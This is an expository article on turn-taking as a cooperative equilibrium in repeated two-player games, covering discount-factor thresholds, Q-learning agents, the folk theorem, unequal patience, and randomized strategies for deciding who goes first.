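# Turn-taking as a cooperative equilibrium among learning agents, and the role of the discount factor

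## Repeated games, alternation and the discount factor

Turn-taking is one way for agents with conflicting interests to share something that only one of them can use at a time. For example, two devices might share a radio link that carries one transmission per time slot. If both transmit, the signals collide and neither message arrives. If both stay silent, the slot is wasted. If only one transmits, it gets the whole benefit of the slot and the other gets nothing. The devices can't divide the benefit of a single slot fairly, but they share the link over many slots, so one can transmit in the odd slots and the other in the even ones.

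People have long settled such conflicts by taking turns. Lau and Mui (2003), in *Achieving Intertemporal Efficiency and Symmetry through Intratemporal Asymmetry*, cite fishermen in Alanya, Turkey, who rotate fishing spots, and farmers in Spain and the Philippines who rotate the use of irrigation systems. They also cite a laboratory game in which 21 of 24 pairs of subjects began taking turns within five rounds. Papadopoulos, Freire and colleagues (2026), in *The Coordination Gap*, give wireless networks, conversation and animal calls as further examples of turn-taking.

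Turn-taking, or alternation, here means a pattern in the players' behavior that the rules do not impose. Both devices choose simultaneously in every slot, and either could transmit out of turn. In chess, or in bargaining where buyer and seller make offers one after the other, the rules let only one player act at a time, so neither has to resist acting out of turn. Theorists call these "games with alternating moves", but "alternation" here does not refer to them.

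### Three families of stage games

Game theorists call the single slot the stage game, meaning the one-round game that the players repeat. In the simplest version, two players each choose one of two actions, usually called "cooperate" and "defect", and each receives one of four payoffs: T for defecting on a cooperator, R for mutual cooperation, P for mutual defection, and S for cooperating with a defector. On the radio link, to defect is to transmit and to cooperate is to hold back, so the usual names imply more moral judgement than they need to. When the two players choose differently, the defector has a good turn, worth T, and the cooperator has a bad turn, worth S. Lau and Mui call the actions Tough and Soft, which fits better, and write h, s, t and l for T, R, P and S.

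The best-known stage game is the prisoner's dilemma. *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?* (Garrido-Merchán, 2026) uses the following payoffs. The first number in each cell goes to the player who chooses the row.

| | Other cooperates | Other defects |
|---|---|---|
| **Cooperate** | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
| **Defect** | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

Defecting yields a payoff 2 higher than cooperating against a cooperator and 1 higher against a defector. Two players who meet once therefore both defect and get 1 each, although both would prefer the 3 they would get from mutual cooperation. Over two rounds, alternation gives each player 5, which is better than mutual defection but less than the 6 from mutual cooperation. Taking turns is the best joint plan in a prisoner's dilemma only where T + S exceeds 2R. Lau and Mui call this the non-standard version and take their example from a textbook case about building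 an irrigation project. If T were 7 in the table above, players who took turns exploiting each other would each average 3.5 a round.

Chicken takes its name from two drivers who head straight for each other, each hoping that the other will swerve. Swerving counts as cooperation. Garrido-Merchán's payoffs are these:

| | Other swerves | Other goes straight |
|---|---|---|
| **Swerve** | 6, 6 | 2, 7 |
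| **Go straight** | 7, 2 | 0, 0 |

The ranking differs from the prisoner's dilemma only in that P is now the worst payoff, below S. A driver who is sure that the other will go straight does better to swerve. An outcome in which one driver swerves and the other goes straight is therefore stable even in a single round. The difficulty is that there are two such outcomes, with opposite winners. With these payoffs, alternation again earns less than mutual restraint, 4.5 a round against 6, though it would earn more if R were 4.

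In Battle of the Sexes, a couple want to spend the evening together but disagree about where. Insisting on one's own favourite counts as defection, and giving way counts as cooperation. They end up apart if both insist, and also if both give way, because each then goes to the other's favourite. In the Battle of the Exes, which Papadopoulos and colleagues take from experiments with human players, two people want to avoid each other, and one of the two places they might go is better than the other. The two games have the same structure once the actions are labelled "yield" and "insist".

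| | Other yields | Other insists |
|---|---|---|
| **Yield** | 0, 0 | 2, 3 |
| **Insist** | 3, 2 | 0, 0 |

Mutual cooperation is worthless here, and alternation is the natural solution because no round is wasted and each player averages 2.5. Players who meet only once and want to treat each other symmetrically have to choose at random. Lau and Mui's formula for the probability that each insists on the larger payoff, (T−R)/(T+S−R−P), gives 3/5 for this table. They miscoordinate so often that each gets 1.2 on average, less than the 2 a player gets on the worse turn when alternating.

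The radio link is closely related to this game, with T = 1 and the other three payoffs all 0. Papadopoulos and colleagues study a version for any number of players, which they call the Honey-Jar Game, and stress that even with two players it is not equivalent to the Battle of the Exes. In the Battle of the Exes the player who yields still gets 2, whereas on the link a device that yields gets 0, the same as in a collision. A device whose rival always transmits therefore loses nothing by transmitting too. If a collision also does some harm, such as draining the battery, P drops below S and the link becomes a game of Chicken.

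Whether S lies above or below P matters a good deal for turn-taking, and small changes in the payoffs can reverse their order. In Lau and Mui's fishing example, two fishermen choose between a good spot and a bad one and split the catch if they choose the same spot. Suppose the good spot is worth 160 and the bad one 40. If one fisherman is at the good spot, the other gets 80 by joining him and 40 by going to the bad spot, so he joins him, as in a prisoner's dilemma. If the bad spot were worth 100, he would rather have it to himself. He is indifferent when the good spot is worth exactly twice as much as the bad one. When it is worth more than that, taking the bad spot is a sacrifice, and only the prospect of later turns at the good spot can make it worthwhile.

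### Strategies and equilibria

In a repeated game, the players play the same stage game in rounds 0, 1, 2 and so on, and each sees both players' moves before the next round begins. A strategy specifies an action, or a probability for each action, for every possible history of play. Most research on simple agents considers only strategies that depend on the previous round alone. *Evolutionary instability of selfish learning in repeated games* (2021) represents such a memory-one strategy as five probabilities of cooperating, one for the opening round and one for each of the four possible outcomes of the previous round. *Learning to cooperate in a changing world* (Geng, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes three memory-one strategies that come up constantly. A player using tit-for-tat (TFT) copies the other player's last move. A player using grim trigger (GRIM) cooperates until the other player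 defects, then defects forever. A player using win-stay lose-shift (WSLS) cooperates if both players made the same move in the previous round and defects if they did not.

| Last round (own move, other's move) | TFT | GRIM | WSLS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both cooperated | cooperate | cooperate | cooperate |
| Cooperated, other defected | defect | defect | defect |
| Defected, other cooperated | cooperate | defect | defect |
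| Both defected | defect | defect | cooperate |

A pair that takes turns only ever uses the two middle rows, so those rows determine whether it can alternate. To keep the pattern going, the player who has just cooperated must defect and the player who has just defected must cooperate. TFT has these entries, so two TFT players who open with different moves will swap roles for ever. Two WSLS players in the same position both defect in the next round and both cooperate after that, so they stop alternating immediately. Two GRIM players both defect from the next round on.

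A pair of strategies is a Nash equilibrium if neither player can gain by changing its own strategy while the other keeps to its plan. In repeated games, this definition lets players rely on threats they would never carry out. Suppose two Chicken players take turns, and each plans to go straight forever if either breaks the pattern. Neither gains by breaking it, so this is a Nash equilibrium. But after a breach, both would get 0 a round, and either could get 2 by swerving. Subgame-perfect equilibrium rules out such plans by requiring that no player could gain by deviating after any history, including histories that the plans would never produce. Garrido-Merchán equates this requirement with the principle of optimality in dynamic programming, under which an optimal plan must also be optimal from every later point.

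### What the discount factor stands for

To compare streams of payoffs, a player needs a way to add up rewards that arrive at different times. The usual way is to multiply each reward by δⁿ, where n is the number of rounds until it arrives and the discount factor δ lies between 0 and 1, and then add the results. The discount factor can represent three rather different things.

Economists interpret δ as time preference. A player with δ = 0.9 values 10 in the next round as much as 9 now, and a patient player has δ close to 1.

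The discount factor δ can also be a continuation probability. If there is a 95% chance after each round that the players will meet again, then round n takes place with probability 0.95ⁿ, and a player with no time preference should weigh future rewards as if δ were 0.95. When both effects are present, they multiply, so a time preference of 0.99 and a continuation probability of 0.95 give a δ of about 0.94. This interpretation requires an uncertain end. If both players know which round is the last, the problem changes, because neither can promise or threaten anything beyond that round.

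In machine learning, δ (usually written γ) is a setting that the programmer chooses. Geng and colleagues describe it as how much agents value future rewards, but it also keeps the sum of an endless stream of rewards finite. In *Q-Learning*, which gives the original proof that Q-learning works, Watkins and Dayan (1992) rely on δ being below 1 for this reason. They note that δ can equal 1 if the process is certain to end eventually. The chance of ending then has the same effect as discounting, as it does when δ is interpreted as the probability that the game continues.

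The discount factor δ set in an agent's code need not match the situation in which the agent operates. Two learners may meet a million times while the δ in their update rule gives almost no weight to payoffs more than a few dozen rounds away. Garrido-Merchán therefore warns that an experiment on cooperation meant to measure the learning algorithm can instead measure the chosen discount factor.

The effective horizon, 1/(1−δ), expresses δ as a number of rounds. It is the sum of the weights 1 + δ + δ² + …, and if δ is read as the probability that the game continues after each round, it is also the expected number of rounds.

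| δ | Effective horizon | Weight of a reward 10 rounds later | Weight of a reward 100 rounds later |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 10 rounds | 0.35 | 0.00003 |
| 0.99 | 100 rounds | 0.90 | 0.37 |
| 0.999 | 1,000 rounds | 0.99 | 0.90 |

Rewards beyond the horizon still count, and for each of these values they carry a little over a third of the total weight. Near 1, a small change in the discount factor also changes the horizon a lot. Raising it from 0.99 to 0.999 makes the horizon ten times longer.

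### The value of an alternating stream

A player who takes turns and has the good turn first receives T, S, T, S and so on. The discounted sum is T + δS + δ²T + δ³S + …, which is the pair T + δS repeated every two rounds with weight δ² each time, and so comes to (T+δS)/(1−δ²). Multiplying by 1−δ turns a discounted sum into a per-round average that one can compare directly with the payoffs in the tables. Since 1−δ² is (1−δ)(1+δ), the result is

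- (T+δS)/(1+δ) for the player who has the good turn first,
- (S+δT)/(1+δ) for the player who has it second.

With the prisoner's dilemma values T = 5 and S = 0, the averages are:

| δ | Good turn first | Good turn second | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 3.33 | 1.67 | 1.67 |
| 0.9 | 2.63 | 2.37 | 0.26 |
| 0.99 | 2.51 | 2.49 | 0.03 |

The two averages add up to T + S, here 5, whatever δ is. Greater patience evens out the shares without making alternation more productive, and going first matters less as δ grows. In the totals that Lau and Mui work with, before conversion to a per-round average, the advantage of starting with the good turn is (T−S)/(1+δ). It falls from 3.33 at δ = 0.5 to 2.63 at δ = 0.9, but never drops below half of T−S. A very patient player therefore still prefers to start, although the advantage is small compared with everything else the player expects to earn.

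The first row also shows that players can disagree about whether to alternate. Steady mutual cooperation gives each player 3 a round. At δ = 0.5, the player with the first good turn gets 3.33 from alternating and so prefers it, but its partner gets only 1.67, and the pair's total is lower than under mutual cooperation. At δ = 0.9, both players prefer mutual cooperation.

### Learning by trial and error

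So far the players have known the game and have been able to work out what a plan is worth. A learning agent starts without that knowledge. The simplest method in wide use, and the one behind many of the experiments on turn-taking, is Q-learning. The agent keeps a table with one number Q(x, a) for every situation x it can distinguish and every action a, an estimate of the discounted reward it will collect if it takes a in x and acts as well as it can afterwards. After each step it sees the reward r and the new situation y, and it corrects one entry of the table:

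Q(x, a) ← (1−α)·Q(x, a) + α·[r + δ·max_b Q(y, b)]

The learning rate α, between 0 and 1, sets how far new evidence moves the old estimate. The term in square brackets is the reward just received plus δ times the best value the agent currently expects from the new situation, so a more patient agent gives that future value more weight. Most of the time the agent takes the action with the highest entry. With a small probability ε, the exploration rate, it picks at random to keep testing the alternatives. An agent that remembers one round of a two-player game has four situations and two actions, so it has eight numbers to learn. *Symmetric equilibrium of multi-agent reinforcement learning in repeated prisoner's dilemma* (2021) gives formulas for all eight. For example, when both players follow GRIM and both have just cooperated, the entry for cooperating again is R/(1−δ) and the entry for defecting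 is T + δP/(1−δ). With the payoffs above and δ = 0.9, these are 30 and 14.

Watkins and Dayan proved that Q-learning's estimates converge to the correct values, provided that the agent tries every action in every situation infinitely often and the learning rate shrinks at a suitable pace. The proof also assumes that the chances of each reward and each next situation depend only on the current situation and action. A second player satisfies that assumption as long as its strategy stays fixed. Garrido-Merchán works out the case of an agent facing a TFT player with δ = 0.6. There are only two situations, depending on whether the TFT player is about to cooperate or defect. The best policy is to do the opposite of what the TFT player is about to do, so the two players alternate, with the agent getting the higher payoff first. This policy is worth 7.81 in total, against 7.5 for cooperating throughout,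 and a single Q-learner could find it by trial and error.

If the other player is learning too, the assumption fails. On the radio link, transmitting yields a reward of 1 while the rival still usually waits. As the rival's updates make it more likely to transmit, the same action in the same situation starts to yield 0. *A Modular Perspective for Modeling MARL Systems* (2026), which describes systems with several learners, notes that an environment can be stationary in itself but non-stationary for each agent in it, and that this effect is stronger the less the agents know about each other's policies. Old experience also becomes outdated, since it records how the rival used to behave. The convergence theorem therefore doesn't cover two such learners, and they may never reach alternation even if it is an equilibrium of their game.

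## When taking turns is an equilibrium

Alternation is an equilibrium if neither player can gain by leaving it. A player on its good turn has little reason to leave, because it is getting T and would get only R by yielding as well. The temptation comes on the bad turn, when a player gets S by yielding and would get P by insisting. It therefore yields willingly in Chicken and Battle of the Sexes, where S is larger than P, but needs the prospect of later rounds in the prisoner's dilemma, where P is larger. Lau and Mui (2011), in *Using turn taking to achieve intertemporal cooperation and symmetry in infinitely repeated 2 × 2 games*, build their analysis on this difference. They call games with S above P "accommodating" and games with P above S "mutual-tough". (Figures without a source in what follows are own arithmetic from the payoffs.)

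### Games in which yielding is already the best reply

Suppose two Chicken players follow a fixed schedule. In even rounds player A goes straight and player B swerves, and in odd rounds they switch roles, whatever has happened before. With the payoffs used earlier (T = 7, R = 6, S = 2, P = 0), B gets 2 by swerving in an even round and 0 by going straight, while A gets 7 by going straight and 6 by swerving. Neither player's current move affects later play, so both do best to follow the schedule after every history. The pair of strategies is therefore a subgame-perfect equilibrium.

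This argument doesn't depend on δ, so it holds even for players who ignore the future and for two players with different discount factors. It also holds when the players know which round is the last. In the final round of a ten-round match, the player due to swerve still gets 2 by swerving and 0 by going straight, as in every earlier round. The players need to know whose turn it is, but they don't need to threaten punishment to keep each other taking turns.

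Lau and Mui prove a related result for players who have no preset schedule and must randomize until they start alternating. In accommodating games, their turn-taking strategy is a subgame-perfect equilibrium for every δ between 0 and 1. A player who refuses to yield on its bad turn loses S − P immediately and gives up the good turn it was due in the next round.

The radio link lies on the border between the two families because S and P are both 0. Alternation is still an equilibrium at every δ, and Lau and Mui's earlier working paper treats this borderline case of the repeated game like the accommodating one. But in a known last slot, the silent device is indifferent between transmitting and staying silent. If transmitting gave it any private benefit, alternation would depend on future slots, as it does in the prisoner's dilemma.

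Taking turns is an equilibrium for these Chicken players, but both would earn more by always swerving. That requires some patience, because either player could gain 1 in a round by going straight. The harshest punishment is for the other player to go straight forever afterwards, which leaves the offender with 2 a round. Always swerving is then sustainable if 6 ≥ (1−δ)·7 + δ·2, or δ ≥ 1/5. Two players with δ = 0.1 could therefore keep taking turns but couldn't sustain always swerving, even though both would prefer it.

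### The threshold in the prisoner's dilemma

In the prisoner's dilemma, suppose that two players alternate and that both defect forever once either of them breaks the pattern. A player about to take its bad turn can expect an average of (S+δT)/(1+δ) a round if it continues. If it defects, it gets P now and P in every later round. It continues if

(S+δT)/(1+δ) ≥ P.

Multiplying by 1+δ and collecting terms gives δ(T−P) ≥ P−S, so the condition is

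**δ ≥ (P−S)/(T−P).**

The numerator is what a player gives up on a bad turn compared with mutual defection. The denominator is what it gains on the good turn one round later. With T = 5, R = 3, P = 1 and S = 0, a player gives up 1 now to gain 4 in the next round, so δ must be at least 1/4. R doesn't appear in the formula because players who alternate never cooperate in the same round. The threshold is below 1 only if T + S exceeds 2P, which means that alternation must have a higher average payoff than mutual defection.

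The threat to defect forever after a breach is credible here because mutual defection is an equilibrium of the stage game. Two Chicken players could not credibly threaten to both go straight forever, since each would do better by swerving when the other goes straight.

No strategies can make strict alternation an equilibrium when the discount factor is below (P−S)/(T−P). A player who always defects gets at least P in every round, whatever the other player does, so no punishment can be worse than getting P forever.

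Lau and Mui derive the same expression in a different way. In their model, a breach sends both players back to randomizing between the two actions until one insists and the other yields. As δ falls towards the threshold, the probability of insisting in this phase has to rise towards 1, so the phase increasingly resembles permanent mutual defection. In their example, a prisoner's dilemma with payoffs 6, 2.3, 2 and −1, the threshold is 0.75. At δ = 0.7, a player on its bad turn expects an average of 1.88 from continuing and 2 from defecting, so turn-taking breaks down.

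Lau and Mui find that the threshold is the same under a much milder punishment, which restarts the pattern after a breach with the offender on its bad turn and the other player on its good turn. This is because a player who skips its bad turn gets P for that round and then faces the same bad turn in the next one. If skipping it once is worthwhile, so is skipping it again, and the player ends up with P forever, just as it would under the harsh punishment. The milder punishment is far better if players sometimes make mistakes, because an accidental defection on a bad turn leads to only one round of mutual defection instead of ending cooperation for good.

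In the fishing example, the threshold for δ falls to zero at the boundary between the two families of games. When the good spot is worth 160 and the bad spot 40, a fisherman who takes the bad spot instead of sharing the good one gives up 40 now and gains 80 in the next round, so he needs δ ≥ 1/2. The threshold rises to 0.875 if the bad spot is worth only 10. It falls to 0.125 if the bad spot is worth 70, and to zero if it is worth 80. Above 80, the game is accommodating, and any δ will do.

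The threshold also depends on how soon the good turn follows the bad one. If the players swap roles every k rounds, a player starting its bad spell must wait k rounds for a good turn, and the condition becomes δᵏ ≥ (P−S)/(T−P). With payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0, the minimum δ is 0.25 if they swap every round, 0.5 if they swap every second round, 0.76 every fifth and 0.87 every tenth. Tossing a fair coin each round to decide who gets the good turn also requires a higher δ than alternating every round. The player who loses the toss has only an even chance of a good turn next time, so the threshold becomes 2(P−S)/(T−S), or 0.4 with the same payoffs.

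### Alternation compared with steady cooperation

Two players in a prisoner's dilemma could also try to cooperate in every round. Under the same threat of permanent defection, a player who cooperates gets R a round. If it defects, it gets T once and P from then on, an average of (1−δ)T + δP. Cooperation is therefore an equilibrium if

**δ ≥ (T−R)/(T−P).**

The two thresholds have the same denominator. Alternation needs less patience than steady cooperation when P − S is smaller than T − R, which is the same as

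**T + S > R + P.**

This condition differs from the one that determines which pattern has the higher payoff. Alternation has a higher average payoff than mutual cooperation when T + S > 2R, which is harder to satisfy because R is larger than P. In games that meet only the first condition, alternation is easier to sustain than mutual cooperation but less rewarding.

| T, R, P, S | Minimum δ for alternation | Minimum δ for steady cooperation | Mean payoff, alternation | Mean payoff, steady cooperation |
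|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5, 3, 1, 0 | 1/4 | 1/2 | 2.5 | 3 |
| 8, 3, 1, 0 | 1/7 | 5/7 | 4 | 3 |
| b, b−c, 0, −c | c/b | c/b | (b−c)/2 | b−c |

The first row is such an in-between game. At δ = 0.4, two players can sustain alternation but not mutual cooperation, which would give them both more. Raising T to 8 makes mutual cooperation much harder to sustain, because the gain from defecting grows from 2 to 5. It also makes alternation easier to sustain, because a player who waits receives the larger T on the next turn.

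The last row is the donation game, in which a cooperator gives up c so that the other player gains b. Steady cooperation and alternation have the same threshold in this game. With c = 1 and b = 4, both need δ ≥ 1/4. Alternation has no advantage here, since it needs as much patience as steady cooperation and produces half the total payoff.

Alternation is harder to sustain in some other prisoner's dilemmas. Dal Bó (2005), in *Cooperation under the Shadow of the Future*, tested one game of each type on students at UCLA, with payoffs of 100, 65, 35, 10 in one game and 100, 75, 45, 10 in the other. He predicted what the students could sustain using results from Stahl (1991), in *The graph of prisoners' dilemma supergame payoffs as a function of the discount factor*. Stahl analyzed subgame-perfect equilibria in which players can coordinate through a random signal that both see. Dal Bó obtained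 the following predictions, where a one-sided outcome means that one player cooperates and the other defects.

| δ | 100, 65, 35, 10 | 100, 75, 45, 10 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | mutual defection only | mutual defection only |
| 1/2 | mutual defection, one-sided outcomes | mutual defection, mutual cooperation |
| 3/4 | all outcomes | all outcomes |

The results in this table follow from the two formulas above. In the first game, alternation needs a δ of at least 0.38 and steady cooperation needs at least 0.54, so δ = 1/2 is enough only for alternation. In the second game, alternation needs at least 0.64 and steady cooperation at least 0.45, so the order is reversed. The games differ by only 10 points in two of the four payoffs.

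Dal Bó set δ by rolling a four-sided die after each round to decide whether the match continued. At δ = 1/2, both players cooperated in almost 19% of rounds in the game where mutual cooperation can be an equilibrium outcome, and in less than 3% in the game where it can't. The students' behavior depended on which outcomes were equilibria, although most pairs still failed to reach the best one. He also displayed a random number on a screen to help players coordinate, but noticed that they ignored it. Players who alternate don't need such a signal, because they can tell whose turn it is from the previous round.

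### A known last round

In the prisoner's dilemma, these thresholds assume that the players never know that they have reached the last round. Suppose instead that both know the game will last exactly ten rounds. In round 10, the player due to take the bad turn will never be repaid for it, so it defects. In round 9, the other player is due to take the bad turn in return for the good turn in round 10. It can work out that this good turn won't come, so it defects too. The same reasoning applies to every earlier round, so the only subgame-perfect equilibrium is defection throughout. This is true however patient the players are and however long the game is, as long as both know when it ends.

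A fixed upper limit has the same effect even if the game usually ends sooner. Suppose the players continue with probability 0.95 after each round but always stop after round 100. Both would defect in round 100 if they reached it, so both would also defect in round 99, and so on back to round 1. Treating this game as if it had no limit and δ were 0.95 would give the wrong equilibrium.

People react to a known end, but they don't carry this reasoning all the way through. Dal Bó compared games of exactly four rounds with games that ended at random after an average of four rounds. In the first round, 35% of players cooperated when the length was fixed and 46% when it was random. By the fourth round, the figures were 11% and 35%. The 11% is close to the rate in games played only once, as the theory predicts for a final round. But players who reasoned back from the end would never cooperate, so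 the theory does not predict the 35% in the first round of the fixed-length games. These figures count all cooperative moves, so they are evidence about unravelling in general, not specifically about pairs that take turns.

A known end leaves players more options in Chicken, because the stage game has two equilibria and each player prefers a different one. Alternation in the final rounds can therefore reward earlier cooperation. Take a three-round match with the payoffs 7, 6, 0, 2 (again in the order T, R, P, S). Both players plan to swerve in the first round, then each go straight once in the last two rounds while the other swerves. If either goes straight in the first round, the other goes straight in both remaining rounds. The offender gains 1 and loses 5 later, so the plan works for both players if δ² ≥ 1/5, or δ is at least about 0.45. In a prisoner's dilemma, the final rounds can't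 serve as a reward, since mutual defection is the only stage-game equilibrium.

### How patience can undo alternation

More patience makes alternation easier to sustain if players treat every departure from the pattern as a breach, as in the cases so far. Simple strategies often don't treat departures this way. For example, two tit-for-tat (TFT) players alternate if one starts by cooperating and the other by defecting, and each can leave the pattern in two ways.

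A player can defect on its bad turn, when it is due to cooperate while the other player defects. The other player copies this defection in the next round, and both then keep defecting. Deterring the first defection requires δ ≥ (P−S)/(T−P), as before.

A player on its good turn can cooperate instead. The other player was due to cooperate in that round as well, and both then cooperate from there on. The player gives up T − R now, but in the next round it gets R where it would have got S. It keeps to alternation only if (T+δS)/(1+δ) ≥ R, which rearranges to δ ≤ (T−R)/(R−S). So TFT is a best response to TFT along the alternating path only if

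**(P−S)/(T−P) ≤ δ ≤ (T−R)/(R−S).**

For payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0, this window runs from δ = 1/4 to δ = 2/3. Garrido-Merchán's learner did best by alternating with a TFT player at δ = 0.6, which is inside the window. At δ = 0.7, alternating from a first payoff of 5 is worth a discounted total of 9.80, while cooperating throughout is worth 10. A learner this patient therefore does better to cooperate throughout, which benefits both players because their average payoff rises from about 2.5 a round to 3.

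The upper limit on the discount factor disappears if T + S > 2R. T − R is then larger than R − S, so a player who cooperates on its good turn loses more now than it gains in the next round, even without discounting. With the payoffs 8, 3, 1, 0, the formula gives an upper limit of 5/3, but a discount factor cannot exceed 1. Players therefore have no reason, however patient they are, to switch from alternation to steady mutual cooperation, which gives a lower average payoff.

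The window exists if T + S > R + P, because the lower limit is then below the upper one. The same condition decides which pattern needs less patience. In the donation game, the limits meet at δ = c/b, so even a small change in patience makes one of the two departures profitable. In Dal Bó's second game, the lower limit is 0.64 and the upper limit is 0.38, so two TFT players who are alternating have a reason to stop at any δ.

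The upper limit on δ comes from TFT, not from alternation itself. If both players responded to any departure from alternation with permanent defection, alternation would be an equilibrium at every δ above 1/4, because even cooperating on a good turn would bring punishment. That rule is odd because it punishes generosity. A TFT player responds to generosity with cooperation, which allows the players to reach a better pattern but makes alternation less stable.

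*An Approximate Subgame-Perfect Equilibrium Computation Technique for Repeated Games* (Burkov and Chaib-draa, 2018) notes that a pair of TFT strategies is an equilibrium only for certain discount factors. Subgame perfection is even more demanding, because each strategy must also be a best response after the alternation has broken down, and TFT can fail this requirement. Suppose two TFT players with a discount factor in the equilibrium range both defect by accident in the same round. Their strategies now prescribe defection forever, although either player would gain by yielding once and restarting the alternation.

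When players are free to use any strategy, more patience can also either lower or raise the most that one player can get. *The Maximum Efficient Equilibrium Payoff in the Repeated Prisoners' Dilemma* (Mailath, Obara and Sekiguchi, 2000) studies this maximum in a donation game with b = 2 and c = 1. It considers only efficient equilibria, in which no feasible change could help one player without hurting the other. For δ from 1/2 to just below 0.71, the favored player does best by exploiting the other once and then cooperating forever. Its average payoff is 2 − δ, which falls from 1.5 to 1.29 as δ rises, because the first round counts for less. At δ = 1/√2, about 0.71, the other player is just patient enough to accept a second exploitative round, and the favored player's average jumps back to 1.5.

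When δ is at least 3/4, the favored player can always get 1.5. When δ is just below 3/4, the favored player's best outcome usually ends in a repeating cycle, in which single rounds of exploitation are separated by stretches of mutual cooperation. These cycles are not turn-taking, because the same player benefits from every round of exploitation. They show that a repeating pattern can be an efficient equilibrium without sharing the gains equally.

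### What the folk theorem states

The folk theorem, so called because game theorists knew the result in the 1950s before anyone had published it, generalizes these examples. It relies on two definitions. A pair of payoffs is feasible if it is a weighted average of the payoff pairs in the stage game's table. A player's minmax payoff is the lowest payoff the other player can force on it when it responds as well as it can. In the prisoner's dilemma this is P, because a player who defects always gets at least P.

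When two players have the same discount factor and observe each other's moves, the theorem applies to every feasible pair of payoffs that gives each player more than its minmax payoff. For each such pair, there is some δ₀ below 1 such that, for every δ between δ₀ and 1, the repeated game has a subgame-perfect equilibrium in which the players' discounted average payoffs equal that pair. With three or more players, the theorem also requires a condition ensuring that the others can punish one player and reward those who carry out the punishment.

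δ₀ depends on the game and on the payoffs the players are trying to reach. No single level of patience is enough for every game, because the alternation threshold approaches 1 as T + S falls towards 2P. Berg and Kärki (2018), in *Critical Discount Factor Values in Discounted Supergames*, calculate how patient players have to be to reach all the payoffs covered by the theorem in symmetric two-action games, and conclude that the required discount factors are not that high in many of these games.

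With payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0, the theorem covers every feasible pair of average payoffs in which both players get more than 1. Alternation gives roughly (2.5, 2.5), and mutual cooperation gives (3, 3). The players could also rotate unequally, with one taking the good turn in two rounds out of three. The disadvantaged player then averages about 1.67, which is still better than permanent mutual defection. At the start of its two bad turns, it keeps to the pattern if 5δ²/(1+δ+δ²) ≥ 1, which requires a δ of at least about 0.64. If the favored player gets three good turns out of four, δ must be at least about 0.87. Mutual defection remains an equilibrium at every δ.

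Greater patience therefore doesn't push players towards a fair division. Two players with δ = 0.3 can sustain one-for-one alternation but neither of these lopsided patterns, while players with δ = 0.9 can sustain all three. The theorem establishes which payoffs are possible but gives no reason to expect one in particular. Lau and Mui point out that it doesn't even determine which of two alternating players should start with the good turn.

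### Unequal patience

The theorem as stated requires both players to have the same discount factor. If their discount factors differ, alternation remains an equilibrium in Chicken and Battle of the Sexes, because neither player's incentive to alternate depends on future payoffs. In the prisoner's dilemma, each player's own δ must meet the threshold. A very patient player can't make up for an impatient partner, and giving the impatient player the first good turn only delays its incentive to deviate by one round.

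When one-for-one alternation fails, giving the less patient player a larger proportion of good turns can help. Suppose the payoffs T, R, P and S are 5, 3, 1 and 0, and the players have discount factors (δ) of 0.22 and 0.9. One-for-one alternation fails because the less patient player needs a δ of at least 0.25. If it gets two good turns for each bad one, its threshold falls to about 0.21, so it accepts the pattern. Its partner now has two bad turns in a row and needs a δ of about 0.64, which it has. The less patient player thus ends up with the larger share. If its δ were below (P−S)/(T−S), here 1/5, it would refuse any bad turn, even in exchange for a good turn in every later round.

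Players who differ in patience can also gain by trading payoffs over time. Lehrer and Pauzner (1999), in *Repeated Games with Differential Time Preferences*, show that these players can often reach average payoffs outside the range that the stage game's payoff table allows. For example, suppose player A has δ = 0.5 and player B has δ = 0.9 in the Battle of the Sexes from earlier, where the two players get 3 and 2 when they coordinate.

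| Pattern | A's average | B's average | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alternation, A first | 2.67 | 2.47 | 5.14 |
| Alternation, B first | 2.33 | 2.53 | 4.86 |
| A gets 3 for two rounds, then B gets 3 forever | 2.75 | 2.81 | 5.56 |

Both players prefer the last pattern to either form of alternation. A cares mostly about the first few rounds and B about the long run, so each gets the better payoff when it matters most to them. With equal discount factors, all three sums would be exactly 5 and one player's gain would be the other's loss. Strict alternation is still an equilibrium here, but it is no longer efficient. Fujishige and Chen (2013) refine this result by showing that a longer horizon generally expands the range of feasible payoffs further, because the players have more flexibility in timing their trades.

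The trade in the table is stable because every round is a stage-game equilibrium. In the prisoner's dilemma, the same plan would give A the good turn twice and then the bad turn forever. With the payoffs 5, 3, 1, 0, A would average 3.75 and B 4.05, so both would do better than with steady cooperation. But after its two good turns, A would get 0 in every round by following the plan and could get 1 by defecting. A plan has to be worth following from every later round onwards, not just at the start. Lehrer and Pauzner find that many trades that give both players acceptable payoffs overall can't be sustained in equilibrium, however patient the players are. The usual folk theorem therefore fails when discount factors differ.

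Experiments suggest that people can find these trades in coordination games. In *Coordination with Differential Time Preferences*, Agranov, Kim and Yariv gave paired subjects different discount factors. They found that even small differences significantly reduced coordination failures, and that the less patient player got the higher payoff first. When the difference was large, pairs typically switched only once instead of taking regular turns. The less patient player had the higher payoff for the first two or three rounds, and the more patient player had it from then on.

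## How two agents settle who goes first

Even when alternation is an equilibrium, the two players still have to settle who gets the first good turn. On the radio link, each device does better if it transmits in the first slot, and any reason for letting one go first applies equally to the other. Suppose both devices run the same deterministic program and start with the same information. They make the same choice as each other in slot 1, so they face the same situation in slot 2 and again choose alike. In every slot they will either collide or both stay silent, unless something makes their choices differ.

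If the players can communicate, they can agree on an order or leave it to chance. The fishermen in Alanya, for example, draw lots for their spots. Players who can't communicate have no common lottery, but each can still randomize privately. Lau and Mui justify this with Harsanyi and Selten's principle that the solution to a symmetric game shouldn't depend on which player is called player 1. This rules out a plan in which player 1 always starts but allows one in which both players randomize in the same way.

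### Randomizing until the choices differ

Lau and Mui call their strategy "turn taking with independent randomizations". With the actions labelled "insist" and "yield", as before, it works as follows:

1. In the first round, each player insists with probability p and yields with probability 1−p, independently of the other.
2. If both made the same choice, both randomize again in the next round.
3. Once one player has insisted and the other has yielded, they alternate. Each player does what the other did in the previous round.
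4. If a player breaks the pattern, both go back to randomizing until their choices differ again.

If one player alone breaks the pattern, both players make the same move, so both know from the previous round that they should randomize. After different moves, the strategy is the same as tit-for-tat. After matching moves, tit-for-tat players would repeat them forever, but these players can return to taking turns because they randomize.

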